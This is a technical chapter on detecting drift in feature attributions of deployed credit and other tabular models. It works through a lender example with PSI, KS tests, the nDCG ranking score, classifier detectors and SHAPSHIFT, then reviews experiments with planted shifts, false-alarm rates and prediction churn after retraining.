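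According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the service runs the comparison every 24 hours by default, and an operator can shorten the interval to an hour. The page lists common causes of a change in importance, including new data sources, changes in logging, seasonal shifts in who uses the service, and updates to another model that supplies one of the features.

Taly and Sato consider an alarm a false positive if changes in the attributions of several features cancel out and leave the predictions almost unchanged. They want a substitute for accuracy while the true outcomes are missing, so such an alarm is a distraction. A lender worried about manipulation would want the alarm, because changes that cancel out don't show up in its approval rate.

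Averaging absolute values also discards the sign of each attribution. If a new scorecard penalised income as strongly as the old one rewarded it, January's attributions would change from +2 and −3 to −2 and +3, but the average would still be 2.4. A KS test on the income attributions would detect the change.

Adding up the attributions of related features before averaging makes a long list easier to monitor. Google Cloud suggests combining a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose into one figure. However, the combined figure hides changes that cancel out within the group. If the lender grouped income and employment as "means", June's approved applicants would get −4 + 6 = +2 and the refused ones −4 + 1 = −3. January's sums are the same, so the group's average would stay at 2.4. The lender should therefore never group a feature it verifies with one it takes on trust.

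### The nDCG ranking score

Clarify, a tool in Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning service, compares the order of the features instead. Its formula, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), comes from research on search engines, where it rewards a ranking for putting the most relevant pages near the top. Clarify sorts the features by their overall attribution in the training data, and again by their attribution in live data. Let $a(f)$ be the training attribution of feature $f$, $f_i$ the feature in position $i$ of the training order, and $f'_i$ the feature in position $i$ of the live order. Then

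$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The divisors are 1 for the first position, about 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third, so displacing a feature from the top lowers the score more than displacing one further down. In AWS's invented admissions model, the live attributions are 0.70 for class rank, 0.20 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.10 for SAT score, the reverse of their order in training.

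| Position | Divisor | Training order | Term | Live order | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | SAT (0.70) | 0.700 | Class rank (0.05) | 0.050 |
| 2 | 1.585 | GPA (0.50) | 0.315 | GPA (0.50) | 0.315 |
| 3 | 2 | Class rank (0.05) | 0.025 | SAT (0.70) | 0.350 |
| Sum | | | 1.040 | | 0.715 |

The ratio is about 0.69. Clarify raises an alert below 0.90, so this reversal would trigger one.

Less drastic changes would not trigger an alert. If the SAT score and GPA swap places and class rank stays last, the ratio is 0.93. If GPA and class rank swap, it is 0.94. The formula uses only the order of the live attributions, so a model with live figures of 0.21 for the SAT score, 0.20 for GPA and 0.19 for class rank would get a perfect 1, even though class rank had gone from almost no influence to nearly a third of the total. With only two features, even a complete reversal goes unreported if the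 second feature's attribution in training was more than about 62 per cent of the first's.

The lender's June figures show how a tie can make a ranking unreliable. Against January's baseline, income and employment tie at 4.0. If the software happens to list income first, the ratio is 1 and there is no alert, but listing employment first gives 0.63. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.82, which is still low enough for an alert.

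According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, Clarify computes one score for all features together, so the log entry has no field for the feature responsible, and an operator who receives an alert still has to find it. In the sample entry, the message for a value of 0.76 is also wrong: it is "exceeds threshold 0.9", but the problem is that the value is below the threshold. Microsoft's attribution monitor uses the same ranking score and requires training data as the reference.

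### A classifier that tells old attributions from new

Mougan and colleagues leave the search for a difference to a second classifier. They first compute attributions for cases from the original population that the model did not see in training, and mark each of these cases with $a_x = 0$. They then compute attributions for the new cases and mark those with $a_x = 1$. The second classifier, $g$, receives only the attributions and learns to guess the mark:

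$$\psi = \arg\min_{\tilde{\psi}} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{old} \,\cup\, \text{new}} \ell\bigl(g_{\tilde{\psi}}(S(f,x)),\, a_x\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\psi$ is the settings of $g$ that minimize the total penalty. In their tests on census data, Mougan and colleagues trained $g$ on half of the cases and measured its AUC on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that $g$ does no better than chance, so they conclude that the model treats the new cases as it treated the old ones. Their $g$ is a logistic regression, a linear method with one coefficient per feature, and the features with large coefficients are those whose attributions changed.

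For the lender, the detector would reach an AUC of 1. Employment attributions are 0 for everyone in January and at least +1 for everyone in June, so a single threshold separates the months. The method requires no repayment data, but it requires enough cases in both periods to train and test a classifier.

The method has no fixed threshold for how far the AUC must be from 0.5 to signal a change. Mougan and colleagues compare their results with the AUC for a held-out set from the original population. A lender could do something similar by splitting January's applicants at random, training a detector to tell the halves apart, and repeating this many times to see what AUCs chance alone can produce.

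A linear classifier cannot detect a change that leaves every feature's average attribution the same in both periods. Logistic regression then does best by setting all its coefficients to zero, which gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever else has changed. In Mougan Navarro's counterexample with the model $x_1 - x_2$, each feature's attributions average zero in both months, so the linear detector would miss a change that only a joint test of the attributions can find. A classifier made of decision trees could find the change, but it has no coefficients, so the lender would also have to explain the detector.

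### Attributions of the loss

None of these monitors reacts when invented careers turn good borrowers into bad ones without changing the distribution of applications. Once repayments are known, an operator can attribute the model's error to the features in place of its score. Mougan and colleagues credit Lundberg and colleagues (2020) with first using explanations to detect changes in a model, by monitoring Shapley values for signs of bugs in the data pipeline. To attribute the error, the operator puts the loss $\ell$ for the true outcome $y$ into the value function:

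$$\text{val}(T) = E\bigl[\ell(f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}}),\, y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X),\, y)\bigr]$$

A positive attribution then means that the feature made the error worse, and a negative one that it helped.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and consider a June applicant who invented a career, got the loan and defaulted. If the lender had judged this person on a random January application, it would have wrongly approved the loan 60 per cent of the time. The starting loss is therefore 0.6, the actual loss is 1, and the attributions must add up to +0.4. If the applicant's income replaces the January income first, their 2 income points and January's 2 employment points lead to a refusal, and the loss falls from 0.6 to 0. Their 8 employment points then raise it to 1. If employment is replaced first, every January application rises above the cut-off, so the loss goes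 from 0.6 to 1, and replacing income then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the attributions are −0.3 for income and +0.7 for employment.

An approved June applicant who repays has the same figures with opposite signs. When 54 of the 60 repay, employment averages −0.56, so it reduces errors overall. When only 40 repay, it averages −0.23, although the score attributions are the same. Attributing the loss can therefore point to the feature behind a concept drift, but only for approved applicants and no sooner than the error rate is available.

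### Splitting a change in the approval rate

The attribution monitors so far start from individual cases and then average. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, start from the average. Their method, developed at the bank JPMorgan, divides a change in a model's mean prediction among changes in the make-up of the population. The mean prediction can be an approval rate if each approval counts as 1 and each refusal as 0. Write $\mu_P$ for the mean in the old population and $\mu_Q$ for the mean in the new one. Then

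$$\mu_Q - \mu_P = \sum_{c \in C} \phi_c$$

Each factor $c$ is a conditional share, such as the proportion of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000, and $\phi_c$ is its Shapley value. The shares come from the splits of a decision tree. Bewley and colleagues avoid joint shares, such as the proportion of all applicants who are employed and earn less than $50,000, because joint shares must add up to 1. Changing one would mean adjusting others, with no good reason to prefer one adjustment over another.

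For everyone who applied in January or June, the lender's scorecard gives the same decisions as a small decision tree. The tree approves applicants with five or more employment points, then approves any of the rest who have five or more income points. In January, no applicants have enough employment points, and 60 per cent of the rest have enough income points. In June, 60 per cent have enough employment points, and none of the rest have enough income points. Combining either month's employment share with either month's income share gives four approval rates.

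| Employment share from | Income share from | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | January | 60% |
| June | January | 84% |
| January | June | 0% |
| June | June | 60% |

Changing the employment share first adds 24 points and changing it second adds 60, so its contribution is the average, +42 points. The income share contributes −42. The method thus shows two large changes that cancelled, leaving the approval rate the same. Bewley and colleagues present the method as a way to explain a shift that somebody has already noticed, but a lender could run it every month, even when the rate is level.

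Most real models consist of many trees or are neural networks, and one small tree cannot reproduce their predictions exactly. The average prediction within a leaf, which is a final group of the tree, may then differ between the two populations. Bewley and colleagues treat all such differences as one extra factor, $\phi_{\text{LeafMeans}}$, and report its size relative to the whole shift:

$$\text{PercentUnexplained} = 100 \times \frac{|\phi_{\text{LeafMeans}}|}{|\mu_Q - \mu_P|}$$

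For a forest of trees, the method analyses each tree and keeps the one that leaves the least unexplained. With 100 trees trained on breast cancer records, the unexplained share ranged from 31.2 per cent for the worst tree to 0.4 per cent for the best. In the best tree, a rise in the share of cases with low values for normal nucleoli, one of the cell measurements, accounted for most of a 25-point fall in the predicted rate of malignancy. In the lender's case, the percentage is undefined because its denominator is zero. The lender could still pick the tree with the smallest unexplained amount, since every tree has the same denominator.

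For a neural network, the method first grows a surrogate, a tree that imitates the model's predictions. An ordinary surrogate turned out to be a poor guide to shifts. Bewley and colleagues therefore grow theirs by choosing splits that reduce

$$I(l) = \bigl(P(l) + Q(l)\bigr) \times \bigl|E_P[f(x) \mid x \in l] - E_Q[f(x) \mid x \in l]\bigr|$$

where $P(l)$ and $Q(l)$ are the shares of the old and new populations in leaf $l$. This favours leaves in which the model's average prediction is the same in both populations. On a diabetes dataset, a surrogate with ten leaves left 73 per cent of the shift unexplained when grown in the ordinary way and 8.1 per cent when grown with this rule. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, the average was below 6 per cent for every type of model they tried.

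A lender can also use surrogates on their own, by fitting one to each month's scores and comparing the splits. A one-split tree reproduces every January score from income and every June score from employment. A simple way to detect the change is to apply January's tree to June's applicants. They all have low income, so the tree predicts a score of 5 for each of them, and its agreement with the scorecard falls from 100 to 40 per cent. Comparing the splits requires more caution, because when two features carry the same information, as the payslip and the tick box did in every past record, a tree may split on either, regardless of which one the model uses.

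### Clusters of explanations

All of these methods can miss a small group. Suppose 1,000 people apply in a later month. Of these, 990 have the same mix of points as January's applicants. A broker has coached the other ten to invent careers, so each has 2 income points and 8 employment points. The lender approves all ten, which raises the approval rate from 60 to 60.4 per cent.

| Monitor, against January | June | Ten invented careers in 1,000 |
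|---|---|---|
| PSI of scores | 0 | 0.0001 |
| PSI of employment | 2.95 | 0 |
| Change in mean absolute attribution of employment | +4.0 | +0.06 |
| nDCG | 0.82 (averaged over the tie) | 1 |
| AUC of the linear detector | 1 | 0.505 |

The PSI of employment is 0 because the 1 per cent substituted for January's empty bin equals the new group's share. The detector can identify all ten applicants but does no better than chance on the other 990, so its AUC is barely above 0.5.

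The individual attributions look quite different. In January, every applicant's income and employment attributions are either (+2, 0) or (−3, 0). The ten brokered applicants all have (−4, +6), far from both. Clustering, which groups similar cases, would put these ten in a group of their own.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced this approach for image classifiers. They computed a heat map for each image, with an attribution for every pixel, and shrank the maps to a common size. They linked each map to the maps most similar to it and looked for groups with many links between their members and few to other maps. A person then looked at examples from each group. One group of horse pictures shared a source tag in the corner, and the classifier had been relying on the tag to recognise horses. The test pictures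 had the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy had not revealed the problem.

The lender can use clustering over time by grouping January's attributions, then tracking what share of new applicants falls into each group and how many are far from every group. The number far from every group would rise with the first brokered application. Real attributions rarely fall into such neat groups, though. The number of clusters depends on the method's settings, a large bank has unusual applicants every day, and somebody has to decide whether a new group is a fraud ring or a new type of honest customer.

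### Choosing the baseline and the reference period

Attribution monitors involve two choices that are easy to confuse: the baseline against which the software computes each attribution, and the earlier period with which the lender compares the results. In the lender example, the choice of baseline alone can reverse the apparent trend in mean absolute attribution.

| Baseline | Income, January to June | Employment, January to June |
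|---|---|---|
| January for both months | 2.4 to 4.0 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Each month's own average | 2.4 to 0 | 0 to 2.4 |
| June for both months | 4.0 to 0 | 4.0 to 2.4 |

Income appears to matter more in June than before when measured against January's baseline, but appears not to matter at all if the lender updates the baseline in June. Both readings are correct. Every June applicant has 4 fewer income points than January's average, which lowers each score by 4, so income explains much of why their scores differ from those of January's applicants. But June's applicants all have the same income, so it cannot explain why the lender approved some of them and refused others.

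For a scorecard that only adds points, the standard deviation of a feature's attributions does not depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline shifts them all by the same amount. The standard deviation falls from about 2.4 to 0 for income and rises from 0 to about 2.4 for employment. It does not show a change that affects everyone equally, such as an extra income point for each applicant, so the lender would still want to chart the average attribution against a fixed baseline.

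Refreshing the baseline especially harms the linear detector. With an additive scorecard, each feature's attributions average zero in any month that serves as its own baseline. The averages are therefore always equal, and the detector's AUC is 0.5 however much the applicants change. The baseline also matters when the lender replaces its scorecard in July with one that drops income. June's applicants all have the same income, so if they are the baseline, income gets an attribution of 0 under both scorecards and the attributions don't show that it was dropped. With January's applicants as the baseline, income's mean absolute attribution falls from 4.0 to 0. A lender comparing two models should therefore use a baseline in which every feature varies.

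The reference period can be fixed or move forward with time. Google Cloud uses "skew" for a difference from the training data and "drift" for a change in production over time, and an operator can monitor both. Only skew detection needs the training data or attributions already computed from it. Microsoft also supports fixed and moving windows. In its example, a monitor that runs on 31 January compares the previous seven days with the 24 days before those.

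A moving window adapts to seasonal changes but can miss gradual ones. Suppose average income points fall by half a point a month for eight months, from 6 to 2, while employment points rise by the same amount. If the lender sets an alarm for changes of more than one point in the average attribution, comparing each month with the previous one never triggers it, because the change is always half a point. Comparing each month with the first triggers it after three months. Someone who knows that the window moves could introduce false applications slowly enough to avoid the alarm.

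Microsoft suggests that operators of models with many features monitor only the most important ones, to save computation and reduce noise. If the features are ranked by their importance in the training data, this approach would have missed class rank, which later became dominant in the admissions example.

### The state of the commercial tools

The large cloud providers are moving away from offering this kind of monitoring as a ready-made product. AWS closed Model Monitor, the SageMaker service that runs these checks on a schedule, to new customers on 30 July 2026. It closed Clarify, which computes the attributions, to new customers on the same date, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features for either.

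Customers must assemble the suggested replacements themselves. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source code built on the monitoring library Evidently AI, which computes PSI and KS statistics for every feature. The version for batches of predictions sends an alert by default when more than 30 per cent of the features have drifted. If only income and employment had drifted among a lender's 20 features, the share would be 10 per cent and the lender would get no alert. A lighter version for live services has a default threshold of 5 per cent and lets the customer name critical features that trigger an alert on their own. For attribution drift, AWS advises customers to compute Shapley values on a schedule with the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify itself uses, but its guidance includes no replacement for the nDCG rule or its threshold of 0.90.

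Google's monitor gets its attributions from Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud deprecated on 16 March 2026 and will shut down on 16 March 2027. Customers who want to continue after that will need another source of attributions, and Google directs them to open-source libraries, including SHAP. A December 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation listed attribution drift as a preview feature, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production workloads. The same copy did not label PSI for inputs and predictions as a preview feature.

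A lender that wants to monitor attributions from 2027 will therefore probably have to run the software itself and choose the type of Shapley value, the baseline, the comparison and the alarm level. The commercial services had set most of these by default.

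## Experiments with deliberately planted shifts

To measure how well a monitor works, researchers need to know what changed and when. Lenders' records rarely show this, so in most experiments researchers alter a dataset or a simulated population in a known way and record which monitors respond.

### Changes that tests on single features miss

Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases with two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, to predict the product of the two features. They then drew another 50,000 cases in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Each feature on its own kept the same distribution, and the KS test found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when nothing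 has changed.) The same test on the attributions of the two features gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

This result was expected, because a correlation between features that a model multiplies raises their average attributions, here from 0 to 0.1. But the average score also rises, from 0 to 0.2, so a lender who charted scores would have noticed the shift too. Mougan and colleagues say in their own summary of the methods that output monitors detect it. The experiment is a good argument against testing inputs one at a time, but it gives no reason to prefer attributions to scores.

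The p-values are also tiny in large part because the samples are so big. The score has a standard deviation of about 1, so with 50,000 cases in each sample, a rise of 0.2 in the average is about 32 standard errors. With 100 cases in each, as in the lender's January and June, the same rise is about 1.4 standard errors, and most tests would miss it.

In a second experiment, the model predicted $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and the correlation between the first two features varied. Mougan and colleagues trained separate detectors on attributions, inputs and scores, and the attribution detector was the most sensitive. It probably did better than the score detector because the third feature adds noise to the score but not to the attributions of the other two. A correlation of $\rho$ moves the average score by about $0.7\rho$ standard deviations, but moves the average attribution of each of the first two features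 by $\rho$ standard deviations. At a correlation of 1, the attribution detector's coefficients were clearly non-zero for the first two features and near zero for the third, so they correctly identified the features involved in the shift, which a detector that receives only scores cannot do.

The comparison with inputs is less informative. A change in correlation doesn't affect the average of any input, so a linear detector could not have detected it from the inputs, but a more flexible classifier might have done well.

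To test for false alarms, Mougan and colleagues added 1 to a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. The KS test detected a shift in the input but not in the attributions or the predictions, so monitoring the outputs would again have worked as well as monitoring the attributions. Of the shifts they planted under a fixed model, only the swap of two uniform features requires attributions to detect, because it leaves the distribution of scores exactly the same.

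The later thesis by Mougan Navarro adds an experiment with two models. The inputs are the same, but the outcome is $x_1^2 x_2$ in the old data and $x_1 x_2^2$ in the new, and a separate model is trained on each. With 50,000 cases, the KS test found a difference between the old and new attributions, but not between the old and new inputs, outcomes or predictions. This result is more useful for a lender that refits its scorecard every year, because the charts of scores and repayments would look the same after the update.

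### Stable rankings under added noise

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that attributions can stay stable while a model deteriorates. They used five datasets, including German credit records and a US survey of household spending, and trained gradient-boosted trees and a random forest (which averages the predictions of many trees) on each. They then altered the test cases in two ways without retraining the models. The first was to add random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second was to multiply each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and move it up or down by an amount chosen to damage performance.

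Before and after adding the noise, Zafar and colleagues ranked the features by mean absolute attribution and compared the top 3, 5 and 10. They measured the overlap of two lists $A$ and $B$ as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of five share four features, they contain six different features, so the overlap is four out of six, or 67 per cent. The second measure, rank agreement, is the share of positions that hold the same feature in both lists.

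The results cover 22 combinations of dataset, noise and model, two of which had a real change. How stable the attributions look depends heavily on the length of the list and whether its order counts.

| List compared | Same features before and after | Same features in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Top 5 | 15 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Top 10 | 12 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

The order of the top ten features changed in 19 of the 22 combinations, although the attributions would look stable to a reader who checked only whether the top three were the same. An alarm set at 70 per cent rank agreement, a level that Zafar and colleagues discuss, would have been triggered in 12 combinations by the top ten alone. Large changes in the attributions can also leave the ranking or the nDCG score unchanged.

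In some of the stable cases, there was little to detect. When Zafar and colleagues added the first kind of noise to the spending survey, the random forest's AUC went from 87.00 to 86.99 per cent and the five largest attributions hardly moved. A classifier that compared the old and new inputs still raised an alarm. Zafar and colleagues treat this as a weakness of attributions, but a lender might prefer a monitor that raises no alarm over noise that has little effect on the model.

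Zafar and colleagues' most serious case uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records who reoffended. They planted a shift in age and race and tracked the random forest's error rates in two groups. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

| Group | False positive rate before | After a weak shift | After a strong shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after a strong shift |
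|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

After the strong shift, the false positive rate had risen by 32.55 percentage points for the protected group and by 26 points for the privileged group. The privileged group's rate grew more in relative terms, to 3.6 times its old level, compared with 1.9 times for the protected group. Age was not among the top five features by attribution before or after the shift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on the stability of SHAP values would certify a model that had become discriminatory.

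The conclusion holds for an auditor who sees only the five top-ranked features, but not for attributions in general. A top-five list cannot show a change in a lower-ranked feature. Zafar and colleagues altered the features of the same people and kept the same model, so false positives could increase only if scores changed. With a fixed baseline, a change in scores also changes the attributions. The full attributions therefore reflected the shift, but the top-five list left it out.

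A plain output monitor would also have detected the strong shift, because the court equivalent of the approval rate changed. False positives rose steeply while accuracy fell by only about four points, so the model must also have correctly flagged many more of the people who did reoffend. If half of the protected group reoffended, the share of the group that the model flagged rose by about 28 percentage points.

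### The surrogate tree as a remedy

Zafar and colleagues also propose monitoring a surrogate model. They fit one small decision tree to the model's predictions on the original test cases and another to its predictions on the altered cases, then compare the five most important features in each. For the spending survey with the first kind of noise, the two trees fitted to the random forest's predictions shared only two of their top five features. For COMPAS, age was in the top five for the original cases but not for the altered ones.

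Small trees are unstable, though, and two trees fitted to different samples from the same population can differ by chance. Zafar and colleagues did not compare trees fitted to two unaltered samples, which they would have needed to do to rule this out. The full framework raises an alarm if the overlap or order of the top features changes too much, if a classifier can tell old inputs from new, or if the model's confidence suggests lower accuracy. It raised an alarm for all 22 combinations tested, but every combination contained a shift, so the result does not show how often the framework would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and call for tests without drift.

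### False alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran such tests, but only on input monitors. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from a census dataset with 14 features, so any alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs. The third detector is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the new batch from the reference data, and it raises an alarm when its AUC reaches 0.6.

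| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| KS test, 5% level | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Classifier on inputs | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A short calculation explains why PSI fails on small batches. When the true shares have not changed, a bin with share $p$ adds roughly $(q-p)^2/p$ to the index, where $q$ is the share in a random batch of $n$ cases. The average of that amount is $(1-p)/n$. Over ten bins the averages add up to

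$$E[\text{PSI}] \approx \frac{10-1}{n}$$

With 50 cases, chance alone gives an average of 0.18 for each feature, and at least one of 14 features will almost always pass 0.2. With 200 cases, the average falls to 0.045. A lender with 100 applicants a month should expect about 0.09, just under the usual rule-of-thumb limit of 0.1 for a stable population. The standard thresholds are useless at that size, so the lender would have to pool several months of data or set its own thresholds.

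Singh's false alarm figures for the KS test seem too low. A single test at the 5 per cent level should give a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests should give at least one on about half of all days. Singh reports less than half a day in 30. Singh's text says that false alarms fell greatly with the Bonferroni correction, the usual safeguard, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. But the detailed results are identical with and without it, so the software may have applied the correction both times. The result for PSI agrees with theory and seems sound, but the KS result is not a reliable estimate of how often uncorrected tests would give false alarms.

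Singh also planted a real shift, raising age gradually over ten days, with 200 cases a day. When the full shift was 5 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30 per cent of the days after the shift began. When it was 20 years, the test raised an alarm on 90 per cent of those days, with the first alarm after two days on average. The classifier never flagged the 5-year or 10-year shifts, and it flagged the 20-year shift on 46 per cent of days. Mougan and colleagues' detector is the same type of classifier but uses attributions instead of inputs, so anyone who uses it has to make a similar compromise when choosing how far the AUC may differ from 0.5.

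Repeated testing is also a problem for attribution monitors. If a lender tests the attributions of 20 features every day at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, it will get at least one false alarm on 64 per cent of days.

### A drift that leaves the inputs alone

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, planted a change that no input monitor could detect. They started from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and trained gradient-boosted trees to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. From the same survey they built a simulator, a set of equations that generates each answer from the answers that cause it. They then supposed that employees go on reporting that their mental health interferes with work, but increasingly treat themselves. In the simulator, this means shrinking the coefficients $\beta$ that link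 interference to treatment:

$$\beta' = (1 + \delta)\,\beta$$

Lafrance and colleagues lowered $\delta$ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Precision dropped below 0.70, the lowest level they had set as acceptable, when the link had lost about 35 per cent of its strength. Over 50 repetitions, the 95 per cent interval for that loss ran from 21 to 44 per cent.

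The standard monitors did not help. KS tests on the three most important features found nothing significant, and a test of how well a few combined variables could reconstruct the inputs never raised an alarm. The third monitor tracked the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, among the 22 features. It passed its alarm level at 14 of the 21 points measured. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to sampling noise, which must be right because the simulator had not changed the inputs, but an operator would have had no way to know that. The third monitor's false alarm rate in this experiment was therefore two in three.

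The experiment did not include an attribution monitor, but no such monitor could have detected pure concept drift, because the classifier still relied on work interference as it had before, even though that feature had become less useful for prediction.

Outcomes would reveal the change if they came soon enough. Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 cases a day, so the whole drift lasted about a month, and set an alarm for a fall of more than five points in precision. With immediate outcomes, the alarm first went off at the seventh of the 21 points and stayed on from the eleventh. A one-week delay moved the first alarm to the eleventh point. With a one-month delay, the simulation ended before any alarm went off. A lender that waits a year or more for defaults would also get no alarm during a drift of this length.

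### Finding a planted feature that nobody has named

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to watch. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a planted artefact to someone who did not know what it was. They trained image classifiers that verifiably relied on artefacts in the training images, then tried attributions, tests for the influence of a chosen concept, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. All three were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact it did not use.

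Credit data are easier in one respect, because every feature is named and its attribution is listed whether or not anyone suspects it. But a person must still recognise that a high attribution is a problem. Someone who didn't know that the lender accepts employment claims without checking them would think employment was a good reason for June's approvals.

The survey experiment is a small test of whether attributions can point analysts to a risky feature. Lafrance and colleagues took the five features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and weakened the causal link behind each in turn. Precision fell below 0.70 only for work interference, and the classifier withstood a weakening of up to 50 per cent in the other four. They argue that SHAP cannot distinguish the risky feature from the others. But work interference had a mean attribution of 2.06, six times that of the next feature (0.34),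 so an analyst who compared the sizes, rather than treating the top five as equally worrying, would have picked it out. The experiment is weak evidence for either view because it covers only five features in one survey.

### How planted shifts differ from real ones

The way researchers plant a shift affects the result. Lafrance and colleagues compared weakening a causal link with a cruder method, shuffling the answers about work interference among respondents. At the strongest setting, shuffling reduced precision to 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the causal change, because it also broke the connection between interference and every other answer. Zafar and colleagues' noise has the same defect because it scales each feature independently. An applicant's income might triple while the other signs of wealth barely change, whereas most economic changes affect related features together. Invented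 applications are the exception, since a fraudster may well submit a combination that no honest applicant would.

A weakness of the causal simulator is that it assumes a particular account of how people answer the survey. Lafrance and colleagues repeated the test with three other causal graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, and the classifier's precision became unacceptable when the link had weakened by 30, 35 or 40 per cent, depending on the graph. The result varied little with the graph, but it does depend on the researchers' choice to weaken the link that the classifier relied on most.

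Tests on real changes are realistic, but nobody knows the right answer. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on California census records from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They applied it to 2018 records from California, the other states and Puerto Rico. For each place, they trained a detector to distinguish the model's attributions for the 2018 records from those for held-out 2014 California records. California's 2018 records were the hardest to distinguish and Puerto Rico's the easiest. To find the features responsible, they refitted the detector on 1,000 random resamples and compared its coefficients with those from resamples of the original data. Citizenship status stood out for Puerto Rico.

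Which places differed most depended on the model. For the model predicting who earned more than $50,000, Kansas was the easiest to tell from the original data, and place of birth, race and weekly working hours were among the features responsible. For the model predicting who had a job, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. A general measure of how much populations differ would not vary with the model, so the detector seems to pick up what matters to a particular model. But the comparison used no outcomes, so its AUCs do not show whether the commuting model was less accurate in Puerto Rico than elsewhere. Researchers also cannot check that citizenship was the true cause, whereas they could with a feature they had shifted themselves.

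Zafar and colleagues also studied one real change by training models on household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The AUC of the gradient-boosted trees fell from 85.6 to 82.9 per cent. Their ten most important features stayed the same, but only two kept their positions. The AUC of the random forest fell about half as much, from 85.9 to 84.5 per cent, and eight of its top ten features kept their positions. In this one comparison, the model whose feature ranking changed more also had the larger fall in AUC.

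Experiments with planted shifts also don't measure how often real shifts happen, and an alarm is hard to interpret without that figure. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of real changes in a lender's decision rationale and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months without a change. Two thirds of its alarms are genuine if the rationale changes in one month out of ten, but only about 15 per cent are if it changes in one month out of a hundred, and staff may then stop investigating them. An experimenter can measure the detection and false alarm rates, but estimating how often real changes happen would require records from lenders over many years.

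## Experiments on retrained models with the same error rate

The model stayed the same for most of the planted shifts, but lenders also replace their models. A replacement can have the same error rate as the old model and still decide many individual cases differently, or decide every case the same way for different reasons.

### Prediction churn

Churn is the share of cases to which two versions of a classifier give different labels. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, code the two labels as 1 and −1 and write it as

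$$C(f_1, f_2) = E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f_1(X)\,f_2(X) < 0\}\bigr]$$

The product is negative exactly when the two models disagree. The formula doesn't use true outcomes, so a lender can compute churn from old applications on the day of an update. The swap sets that Experian describes are lists of the applicants on whom the models disagree, grouped by which model would approve them.

Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on anything from none to 20 per cent of cases. The upper limit comes from Marx and colleagues' bound, and the classifiers reach it if they share no mistakes. When there are only two labels, exactly one model is right in every disagreement, so a retrained model with the same accuracy fixes as many of the old model's mistakes as it adds. New mistakes therefore make up half the disagreements, or churn. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive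 Churn Reduction* (2023) calls these new mistakes negative flips and tries to reduce only them.

An update that improves accuracy can still cause a lot of churn. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, and churn may be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. At 1 per cent, every changed decision is a correction, and ten labelled disagreements are enough to show that the new model is better. At 19 per cent, only 10 in 19 changed decisions are corrections, and the operator has to label almost 1,000 disagreements before the expected surplus of corrections over new errors is statistically significant. A lender that waits two years for labels has a strong reason to prefer an update with low churn.

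Retraining causes churn even if nobody changes the data or the settings, because training a neural network involves random choices such as the starting weights. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) measures the average difference between the predictions of two retrainings of the same network, and treats that as the smallest difference to expect between two real versions. Training two copies together, so that each also learned to match the other's predictions, reduced this difference by 35 per cent.

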